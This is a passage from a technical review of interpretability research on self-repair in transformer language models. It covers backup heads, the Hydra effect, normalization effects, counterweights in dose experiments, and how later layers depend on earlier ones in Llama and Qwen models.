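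Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Conditional Co-Ablation* while developing a method to search for backup heads. In their version of the task, removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. This is about twice the original figure but still small. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. If no other heads had responded, the margin would have fallen by about 1.39 without this increase, so the backups would have restored about four fifths of the loss. However, the heads that oppose the right name also weaken after the ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues classify all seven heads that fit their dose model on this task as counterweights.

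A rise in direct effect doesn't prove that the backups preserve the answer, so Gong and colleagues tested this separately. They removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the response matters, but the drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so something later in the model probably makes up part of the difference.

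The eight documented heads probably don't provide all of the backup either. Freezing eight heads chosen by Gong and colleagues' search method caused a drop of 0.90, more than freezing the documented ones did. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, though this figure varied so much between runs that the true average could be close to zero.

Wang and colleagues also ablated MLP sublayers. The model still did the task well without any single one of them, except the first. But it could no longer do the task when they ablated all the later ones together. As with layers 18 and 19 of Llama3-8B, the sublayers may replace one another, or several small losses may add up.

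### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

This behaviour could be specific to one task in a small model. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in Chinchilla 7B, which has 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball), and measured the logit of the model's most probable next token relative to the average logit.

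For each prompt, they first ran the intact model and computed the direct effect of every attention and MLP sublayer at the last position. They then replaced one sublayer's output at that position with its output on another prompt. They did this with 15 substitute prompts, because a single replacement can happen to raise or lower the logit by itself. The ablated sublayer's direct effect, averaged over the substitutes, was close to zero, as intended, although it varied a lot between individual replacements.

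To find out why the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, they recomputed the direct effects of all later sublayers and added up the changes. When attention sublayer $k$ is the ablated one, this compensatory effect is

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l > k} \Delta\text{DE}(a_l) + \sum_{l \geq k} \Delta\text{DE}(m_l)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is a sublayer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The second sum includes layer $k$ because that layer's MLP sublayer runs after its attention sublayer.

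In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 made the attention sublayer of layer 20 contribute much more to the logit. The contributions of the other later attention sublayers hardly changed. Several later MLP sublayers, which had been lowering the logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

Across all prompts, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, where they were strongest. At that rate, ablating a sublayer that contributes 2 logits to a token lowers the token's logit by 0.6. Its odds relative to a token with an unchanged logit then fall by a factor of 1.8, compared with 7.4 without these responses.

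McGrath and colleagues also fitted a straight line between the direct effect and the compensatory effect across prompts, separately for each layer. At layer 23 the line explained 92% of the variance, which measures how predictable the compensation is, not how large. If later sublayers restored exactly 30% of the loss on every prompt, the line would explain all of the variance, but 70% of the loss would remain. The slope measures the size of the compensation, and it was below one at every layer past 13, so the compensation was incomplete. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP sublayers that lowered the logit less after the ablation. The 92% therefore mostly does not reflect one attention sublayer taking over from another, which is the usual meaning of "Hydra effect".

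The fit was poor at both ends of the network. Ablating early sublayers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there was little direct effect to restore. Very late sublayers have few or no sublayers after them that could compensate.

### Is dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from training with dropout, which would favor models that have backups for their components. If this were the whole explanation, self-repair would occur only in models trained with dropout.

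Chinchilla 7B was trained without any form of dropout or random layer skipping. McGrath and colleagues' result therefore shows that self-repair can develop without dropout. They say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still strengthen self-repair in models like GPT-2. Comparing two language models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout would settle this. The closest comparison in the earlier work on image networks is by Veit and colleagues, who found that stochastic depth made networks only slightly more resilient to deletion.

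It is puzzling that a model trained without dropout learns to cope with an ablation that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training steps occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can do without it. They call this natural dropout, but have no direct evidence for it. The compensation may instead be a side effect of refining an estimate step by step, rather than an adaptation to failure. In the three-block example, each block closes half of the remaining gap, so the blocks after a missing one automatically compensate for it.

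### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads rather than whole attention sublayers, and used ordinary text from the Pile rather than narrow tasks involving names and facts. For Pythia-1B, they recorded each head's direct effect on the correct next token over a million tokens, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. They repeated the experiment on models of several families and sizes.

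For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablating the head alone lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. Some of these heads were in the last layer, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization could have reduced the loss.

Most heads contribute substantially on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all tokens mostly covers cases with nothing to repair. Rushing and Nanda therefore also averaged over just the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers still showed self-repair in all the models they plotted. But the amount varied so much between heads that they rejected any simple rule, such as one in which later components restore 70% of what every late head contributes. Repair was also partial on average, so ablating a head usually left a small but noticeable loss.

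The variation between tokens was even larger. Rushing and Nanda plotted four hand-picked heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. For two of them, changes later in the model clearly made up part of the loss on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. For the other two, a head's direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much the logit would change without that head. One of these, head 14 of layer 20, had substantial direct effects, and they suggest that the model may make up for its loss almost completely.

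On some tokens, the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. On others, there was almost no repair. An average can therefore be misleading. If the model restores all of a head's contribution on half of the tokens and none of it on the rest, the average repair is 50%, although the repair on every token is either 0% or 100%.

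These results are less orderly than the 92% in Chinchilla. Responses to removing single heads were also noisy, although Rushing and Nanda had expected them to be cleaner than responses to removing a whole attention sublayer. The type of text probably explains part of the difference, since factual prompts all require the same kind of answer at the same position, while the Pile mixes code, prose and much else. The 92% is also the best value among 32 layers.

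### Newer and larger models

Gupta and colleagues studied the names task again in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B, and several models of the Pythia and OPT families. They zero-ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant earlier name, in order of their direct effect on the logit difference. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and ran the main comparison on 2,000 new ones.

In GPT-2 XL, removing ten of these heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. When the largest number of heads was removed, the lost direct contributions added up to more than the right name's entire margin over the wrong one. Without any repair, the model should on average have favoured the wrong name, but it still favoured the right one. Llama 3.1 8B also showed self-repair.

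To compare models of different sizes, Gupta and colleagues had to make the damage comparable. With ten heads removed from each Pythia model, repair fell from about 80% of the loss at 410 million parameters to about 29% at 12 billion. But the ten heads contributed anything from 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model. They therefore adjusted the ablation in each model to remove about 0.8 logits. The last column here follows from the other two:

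| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Actual fall in margin | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smaller models, the margin rose slightly after the ablation, so the overshoot Rushing and Nanda found on single tokens can also appear in an average over thousands of prompts. The three larger models restored less than half of the loss. The recovery in the table looks more like a sudden drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. Some of that could be chance, because there was only one training run per size and the reported error bars cover only variation between prompts.

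The larger models still respond to the damage. When Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their outputs from the intact model, the margin fell further at every model size. In the 12-billion-parameter model it fell by an extra 0.30 logits, even though the attention heads' direct contributions had risen by only 0.07 in total. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many heads respond in this model and that some of their changes cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

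Pythia 6.9B restored 32%, while McGrath and colleagues reported about 70% for a model of nearly the same size. These figures are compatible because the experiments differed. McGrath and colleagues removed one attention sublayer at a time and followed the logit of a single token. Gupta and colleagues removed heads from several layers, which may include some heads that would otherwise have contributed to the repair, and measured the difference between two names' logits. If a later sublayer normally lowers both names' logits equally and stops doing so after an ablation, this counts as repair of the single logit but doesn't change the difference.

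Gupta and colleagues also tested milder damage using quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, with fewer bits. When they quantized ten retrieval heads of Pythia-410M to 4 bits with deliberately poor settings, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the margin fell by only 0.54. Compensation therefore occurs even without the unnatural zeros that an ablation puts into the network. With better settings, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in OPT models between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. The trend is more convincing because it appears in two model families, although every result comes from the same names task. It also means that the high repair rates in small models, which researchers find easiest to study, may not hold in larger ones.

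### Pruning many heads at once

Researchers were removing attention heads well before self-repair had a name. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review, reports that in 2019 Michel and colleagues removed 70–90% of BERT's heads with minimal loss, and Voita and colleagues kept 92% of a translation model's performance with only 17% of its heads. These figures are best treated as approximate, since the review mislabels one of GPT-2 small's name movers as a head that suppresses names.

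These results are often cited as evidence of redundancy, but they don't show how much of that redundancy is self-repair, which happens within a single forward pass, with the weights fixed. Many of the removed heads may have contributed little to performance on the tests. Voita and colleagues also had the model learn which heads to remove during training, so the remaining weights could adapt.

Gupta and colleagues measured self-repair in the names task after zeroing half of the heads in each Pythia model, apart from those that suppress names. When they chose the heads at random, the average repair was around zero. Repair was positive when the random selection happened to include many of the top retrieval heads, though it was smaller in larger models. Random removal does less damage to the retrieval heads, so there is less to repair, and it also removes heads that might have compensated. A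 model may therefore tolerate heavy pruning without much self-repair.

### Components that seem not to recover

The first MLP sublayer of GPT-2 small is the clearest example of a part that the rest of the network can't replace. Without it, the model did badly on the names task, much as the language models in the deletion experiments failed without their first layer. The cause may again be that later layers receive an unfamiliar kind of input.

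When a token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes that token more likely to come next. After "Honus Wagner … Honus", for example, it would promote "Wagner". According to Kadem and Zheng, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that removing induction heads damaged a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt but spared other abilities. If other components had fully taken over, this damage should not have occurred.

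But a loss after ablation only rules out complete repair. Ablating a sublayer of Chinchilla also lowers the logit, even though the response restores about 70% at middle layers. To show that induction heads have no backup, one would have to know how much damage to expect without any response. This is especially difficult when induction heads act through other heads. In the names task, they help provide the S-inhibition heads with the position where the repeated name first occurred. They may contribute nothing directly to the answer's logit, in which case the self-repair formula would miss a replacement, as it would for the step to "spider".

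Some evidence also suggests that induction heads do have substitutes. Wang and colleagues found two other heads in the same circuit that do the same job more simply, by attending directly to the earlier occurrence of the name. Gong and colleagues looked for compensation by removing several types of heads, including induction heads, and scoring how much more important each remaining head became. They also measured how much worse the model did if each head couldn't respond to the removal. The two measures agreed at least slightly in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the score was a weak guide to which heads compensated.

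They also tested eight models other than GPT-2 by starting from an incomplete set of induction heads and adding more. Heads chosen by their score accounted for each full model's response to an ablation better than random heads did. But choosing heads by score gave a larger improvement than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models. Plausibly, a model with many induction heads loses some of the function when a few are removed, while the remaining heads still perform part of it. It is harder to tell from these results whether the remaining heads do more than before or the same as before.

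## Experiments on what does the compensating

Self-repair can come from backup heads that take over the removed component's role, from opposing components whose effect weakens, or from the final normalization. Researchers have tested these mechanisms separately, and they disagree about how often heads that appear to take over actually do.

### A smaller divisor in the final normalization

Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the scale falls to a smaller value $S'$. Rushing and Nanda work out the consequence for the simplest case, a head with no other heads or MLP sublayers after it:

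$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here "logit" is the correct token's logit in the intact model, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, computed with the old scale. The first term is a gain that grows with the whole logit, not just with the head's share of it. The second term is the expected loss, slightly enlarged.

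Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the ablation sets the head's direct effect to zero. If $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets 0.19 of the expected loss of 0.5.

How much the stream shortens depends on the direction of the head's output. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 1. If the output is at right angles to the rest of the stream, removing it leaves a length of $\sqrt{99} \approx 9.95$, which hardly matters. If the cosine between the output and the whole stream is 0.25, removing it leaves a length of $\sqrt{100 - 5 + 1} \approx 9.80$, which gives the ratio of 1.02. Rushing and Nanda suggest that heads that strongly promote the correct token are often aligned with the stream in this way, since other components are probably promoting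 that token too.

They checked this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation lowered the scale on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with another vector, so it makes sense that the norm of the residual stream doesn't always fall.

This kind of repair increases the leading token's margin whether or not that token is correct. A smaller divisor stretches every difference between logits by the same factor, so a lead of 10 grows by 0.2 and a lead of 1 by only 0.02. Normalization therefore looks more important when researchers measure the correct token's logit relative to the average than when they measure the margin between two close candidates, such as the two names in indirect object identification.

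Rushing and Nanda estimated the size of the effect in other models and layers by adding up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP sublayers and attributing the rest of the self-repair to normalization. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers. They regard the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not a precise measurement.

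The 30% average calls for caution, partly because the ratio takes extreme values on single tokens and Rushing and Nanda cut it off at 0 and 100% before averaging. The average could mean that normalization restores 30% of the head's direct effect on every token, or that it restores all of the effect or more on 30% of the tokens and nothing on the others. Rushing and Nanda also describe the 30% in places as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If all later changes together restore 60% of a head's direct effect and normalization restores 30%, then normalization supplies half of the repair.

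Gong and colleagues tested normalization more directly in GPT-2 small. They removed the three name movers but froze normalization at its values from the intact run. They scored each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grew once the name movers were gone. The documented backup heads kept about 80% of their growth with normalization frozen, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Normalization therefore doesn't create the backup response in this task, although it can make unrelated heads appear to compensate slightly.

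### Later components that push back less

Suppose an early component adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Zero-ablating the early component removes both the 1 and the subtraction it triggered, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the definition used here, self-repair is $-0.3 - (-1) = 0.7$, although no other component has taken over the ablated component's function. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

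This happens only if the later component depends on the earlier one. If both respond to some third component instead, the subtraction continues after the ablation and the logit falls by the full 1.

McGrath and colleagues had found this behaviour in whole MLP sublayers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons behind it. They ablated a head just before the last MLP sublayer of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which that sublayer repaired the most. For each token, they picked the neuron with the largest repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the sublayer as a whole usually raised the logit. The selection accounts for some of this pattern, since the neuron whose contribution rises most is likely to have started low.

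A single neuron can contribute substantially to self-repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet on more than 40% of the tokens examined, the strongest repairing neuron in the last MLP sublayer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the strongest repairing neurons vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in such a sublayer also change slightly after an ablation, and that these changes largely cancel out. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron typically had a negative contribution before the ablation, so anti-erasure doesn't fully describe what the sublayer did.

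Attention heads can also erase. The best-known case is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described in *Copy Suppression* (2023). According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, this head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. On the prompt about Mary and John, the name movers make "Mary" the prediction, and head 10.7 then lowers Mary's logit. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the head lowers that logit less.

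### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue in a preprint that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that existed before the deletion. An ordinary deletion can't test this because it compares only two states, with and without the component, so the researchers vary the component's signal in steps.

Take a neuron with the value $u$ on one prompt and $u'$ on its matched counterpart. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta = u' - u$. The experimenter sets the neuron to

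$$u(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

At a dose of $\lambda = 1$, the neuron keeps its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$, it is set to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, so it carries no information about which prompt the model was given. At $\lambda = -1$, it has the other prompt's value.

Setting the neuron to any value $v$ is a dose of $2(m - v)/\Delta$. In the earlier example of a neuron with the values 3 and −1, zero ablation is a dose of −0.5 on the true statement and 0.5 on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but not for every pair. When the two values are close together, $\Delta$ is small and the dose can be extreme.

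In the main experiment, the model judges whether short factual statements are true or false. Each true statement has a false counterpart that differs only in the fact it asserts. Ahmad and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each on 478 to 598 pairs that it judged correctly.

In each model, they first identified one or two neurons with a large influence on the verdict, which they call the core. Setting the core to its value on the opposite statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53–57%. They conclude that the core carries about half of the effect, which seems too high. If the core carried the whole distinction, this change would reverse the margin, a fall of 200%. So if the response is roughly linear, the core's share is closer to a quarter.

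Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 later "directions" respond to the core. A direction is a unit that writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Many of the 81 are single neurons, and others are parts of attention heads. The researchers chose them from the weights alone, by looking for units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie".

To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they held the core at that dose and replaced the direction's activation with the one it has on the counterpart statement, where the core is equally far from the midpoint on the other side. The contribution $E_r$ is the margin that this replacement destroys. It is positive if direction $r$ supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, they found that a straight line describes the contribution fairly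 well:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and it has separate values for true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on some of the signal.

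The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One counterweight is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral that promotes the word "false". On true statements, its constant and its slope are both about −0.40. The line therefore gives a contribution of −0.80 in the intact model (measured −0.77), −0.40 with a neutral core and 0 with an inverted core (measured 0.02). The neuron's opposition to the right verdict fades as the core's signal weakens and then reverses, and the neuron doesn't switch on at any point.

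At $\lambda = 0$, where the core's signal is removed, the strongest counterweight in each of the four models still opposed the right verdict, but less strongly. Rushing and Nanda call this pattern anti-erasure. Stronger interventions reversed many contributions, but of the 53 sign changes that Ahmad and colleagues compared with the fitted lines, 32 came only after full inversion, where the core is beyond its value on the opposite statement.

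The amount of compensation varied a lot between models. With the core fully inverted, the strongest counterweight in Gemma restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama, cancelling the corresponding neuron's response reduced the remaining margin on true statements by only 1.7%.

### How well the straight line holds

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the measurements at doses 1, 0 and −1 before running doses 0.5 and −0.5. The lines' median error on the new measurements was 9% of a direction's response range, and they explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

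This test is weaker than it may seem, because the new doses lie between the old ones, where almost any smooth curve would predict well. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new points with about a quarter of the squared error of the fitted lines. The true response is therefore slightly curved, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. The responses level off beyond full inversion, where only ten of the 68 directions stay on their line.

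A roughly linear response would also be expected from any smooth unit over a narrow enough range of inputs. The more informative result is that the range of values between the two statements is narrow enough for this, and the averages show no sign of a sudden onset.

The weights provide some independent evidence that the coupling belongs to the trained network and isn't a product of the intervention. The slope tended to be steeper where the vector the core writes aligns well with the weights through which the later direction reads the stream (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model). However, the alignment predicts only the size of the slope, not its sign, and it predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

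These results all come from one true/false task with a one-word answer. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to directions selected for their vocabulary, and other directions might divide quite differently.

To test whether the result extends further, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They swapped the two names in 300 pairs of prompts and used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, where they can respond. Seven of them, including five that the paper labels as backups, followed the line with negative slopes. None of the heads that the swap couldn't reach had a slope reliably different from zero.

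Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next head. The slopes of all seven heads labelled as backups add up to only −0.32. By this measure, most of the compensation comes from weaker suppression. The other suppressing head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7, so it probably receives the signal largely through 10.7.

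The backup heads already help before any ablation, as Gong and colleagues measured. They help more as the name movers weaken, so a negative slope doesn't mean that a head opposes the answer in the intact model.

### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

Gong and colleagues instead describe the same heads as dormant backups that the ablation activates. They prove that a backup can be so inactive in the intact model that no measurement of it alone, whether of its activation, its derivative or the effect of ablating it, would distinguish it from an irrelevant component. The two can be told apart only after the primary heads are removed.

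Gong and colleagues' search method, which ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows, placed a documented backup above another randomly chosen head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose loss hurt task performance by a similar amount, the success rate fell to 40%, below the 50% expected from chance. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not just to damage in general. The response also grew as they removed more of the name movers.

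These findings are useful, but they don't show that the backups were inactive before the name movers were removed. A counterweight coupled to the name movers would also respond only when those heads were removed, and its response would also grow step by step.

Suppose a later component has $\text{own} = 0.6$ and $\gamma = -0.6$. In the intact model it contributes $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. When an ablation takes the signal to $\lambda = 0$, it contributes 0.6. To a researcher who compares only these two states, it looks exactly like a backup that was asleep and woke up. Other doses would tell the two apart, as in this example with a backup that switches on once the dose falls below 0.25:

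| Dose $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing counterweight | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Backup with a switch | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Doses between 1 and 0 matter most because they show whether the component responds to a partial loss. One such dose may not be enough, since nobody knows the threshold in advance. A switch that turns on at 0.9 would already give 0.6 at a dose of 0.5, and only a dose above 0.9, such as 0.95, would show it still off. Negative doses also help, because a switch's response stays the same once it is on, while a counterweight's keeps rising.

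Ahmad and colleagues used one dose between the intact and the neutral state, and two more on the way to full inversion. Their strongest counterweights changed steadily over this range, which counts against a single switch with a fixed threshold. But they fitted the lines to averages over hundreds of prompts, which can hide switches whose thresholds differ between prompts. If a component jumps from 0 to 1.2 on every prompt, but its threshold varies evenly from 1 to −1 across prompts, its average contributions at the five doses are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the same as the counterweight's. Ruling this out would require dose curves for individual prompts.

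The distinction between a counterweight and a switch also matters for how the model works without ablation. The strength of a signal varies from one ordinary prompt to the next, and a counterweight would respond to this variation all the time, while a switch with a low threshold would stay off. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, so these heads aren't dormant in general, though they may be on the prompts about Mary and John.

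### Two very different figures for normalization

Ahmad and colleagues also concluded that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the changes they saw. This figure and the 30% that Rushing and Nanda report are shares of different quantities, so they don't contradict each other.

If the ratio of the scales is $g = S/S'$, normalization alone turns a direction's contribution $E_r$ into $gE_r$, a change of $(g-1)E_r$. Ahmad and colleagues compared this change with the observed one for one strongly responding neuron in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the observed change, at a dose of −7, which is far outside the normal range. Between the intact state and full inversion, it never accounted for more than 0.6%. In half of the comparisons, normalization would have changed the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed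 change. It also can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one, because $g$ is always positive.

Rushing and Nanda instead measured how much normalization restores in the whole logit, relative to the removed head's direct effect. With $g = 1.02$ again, a later neuron's contribution of −1 changes negligibly, to −1.02. But the same factor raises a logit of 10 by 0.2, which is a large share of the 0.5 that a removed head might have supplied. Both figures could therefore be right, even in the same model.

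The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, which usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with another that can be as large or larger, so the norm needn't fall, and in some of their tests it rose. They say their result doesn't carry over to deletions, so anyone who deletes a component should still hold the normalization fixed, or measure its effect, before attributing the repair to other components.

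### Why self-repair exists

Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour an explanation they call the iterative inference hypothesis, which is close to the refinement view of residual networks. Under this hypothesis, if an early head fails to do a task, the task remains undone, and a later head that can do it will respond.

Refinement would produce counterweights. In the earlier three-block example with a target of 8, if the previous blocks have contributed $x$, the next one adds $(8 - x)/2 = 4 - 0.5x$, a line with a slope of −0.5.

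To test the idea, Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to its input from the residual stream and ran the head again. For some heads, including one in GPT-2 Medium, the direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added, as if the output also marked the task as done. For other heads it rose, and some showed a mixture. In another test, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, which something between them normally removes. But the test amounts to zero-ablating everything between the two groups, so it has the same drawbacks as other ablations.

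Not every head fits this account. In indirect object identification, the name movers depend on the output of the S-inhibition heads, so these heads aren't just making successive attempts at the same answer. Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired. It is even harder to explain why a layer that refines the answer would work against it. In the intact Qwen model, the strongest counterweight lowers the correct verdict's margin by about 2.9 logits. It might be correcting an overconfident estimate, but the dose experiment doesn't test whether it makes the model's probabilities more accurate.

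Training might instead favour networks that survive the loss of a part. Self-repair in Chinchilla 7B already rules out dropout as the whole reason. Ahmad and colleagues compared their four instruction-tuned models with the base versions, which had only been pretrained, and found that the main counterweights responded in those too. In Qwen, the counterweights restored 22–27% of the destroyed margin in the base version and 9–10% after instruction tuning. So instruction tuning didn't create the response, but this doesn't show that pretraining favoured it because it protects the network. Repair also overshoots on some tokens, which a protective adaptation doesn't obviously explain.

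Finally, self-repair may be a by-product of the intervention. An ablation can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and training doesn't guarantee what happens then. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but the normalization result made them doubt it. They recommend either freezing the normalization or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most.

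Unnatural values can't fully explain compensation, because milder disturbances also trigger it. Gupta and colleagues saw it after storing weights less precisely, and Ahmad and colleagues saw it after setting the neurons to values they take on real statements. Even those values may form an unnatural combination with the rest of the network's, since the core behaves as if the statement were false while much of the network still represents it as true.

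Even if compensation is a by-product, it need not be an artefact of the experiment. A head that suppresses the current prediction, or a layer that corrects a rough estimate, may be useful on ordinary text and only incidentally compensate for an ablation. This currently seems the most plausible reading. It explains why compensation appears in a model trained without dropout, why it can grow gradually with the disturbance and why it doesn't match the loss exactly. It would be more convincing if someone showed how the compensating components help the intact model.

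## Measurements of whether later layers build on earlier results

Computing in steps requires a later layer to use a result that an earlier one wrote, which is a different kind of dependence from self-repair. Deeper models generally score better, and in a comparison of 132 base models, depth predicted the score even after controlling for width. Csordás and colleagues wanted to know whether the extra layers build longer chains of results or just divide the same work into smaller portions, so they measured how much later layers use earlier results in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models.

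Most of their results come from running Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. They chose mathematics because deleting or reordering layers tends to hurt performance most on it.

### The size and direction of each update

For every layer, Csordás and colleagues divided the length of the update by the length of the stream that enters the layer:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

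In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention. The ratio fell less in the Qwen models, and in Qwen 3 32B the late layers contributed more than the early ones.

Some decline is expected. The residual stream gets longer as layers add to it, while normalization keeps each sublayer's input at a standard size, so an update of the same length makes up a smaller fraction of the stream in later layers. But this gradual growth alone wouldn't explain a sudden drop.

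They also measured the cosine between each update and the stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value that it erases something, and a positive value that it strengthens what is already there. In Llama, the cosine was briefly positive, then negative for most of the first half, and became positive again around the middle, where the updates shrank. The cosine is only a rough guide to what a layer does. For example, if the stream is $(10, 0)$ and a layer adds $(-1, 3)$, the cosine is about −0.32, which looks like erasure, although 90% of the update's squared length is orthogonal to the stream.

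### Skipping one layer and measuring the others

The more direct test is an intervention. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer $s$, and compared what each later layer $l$ added to the stream in the two runs. With $\bar{h}$ for the stream in the second run, the relative change is

$$\frac{\big\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \big\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

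If a layer normally adds $(3, 4)$ and adds $(3, 3)$ after the skip, the difference has length 1 and the normal update has length 5, so the relative change is 0.2.

Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama changed the updates made by later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the second-half layers were about as important for the model's output probabilities as the earlier ones. This suggests that the second-half layers contribute to the prediction mostly without depending on one another's results.

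In a variant of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only at positions up to a randomly chosen point in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. This shows whether a layer's output is useful beyond the token where it was computed. In the second half of Llama, the effect almost disappeared except for a few layers at the top. At about the same depth, predictions read with the logit lens began to approach the final ones. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token and doesn't produce intermediate results for further use.

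The other Llama models and the two smaller Qwen models gave similar results, though the pattern was weaker in Qwen. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous tokens, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40.

All of these values are maxima over token positions and prompts. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because a late layer might be needed only rarely, and an average would hide that. A low maximum is therefore fairly strong evidence that dependence is weak on the tokens they examined, but ten problems may not include such a rare case. A high maximum may come from a single token, so the strong dependence in the first half may not be typical.

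A low value may also be low partly because the second-half layers make smaller updates relative to the stream, so skipping one disturbs the later layers less. Tao and colleagues corrected for this in their training study by matching the size of the disturbances, but the procedure here doesn't. Like Block Influence, the measure also reflects the size of a change and not its importance for the answer.

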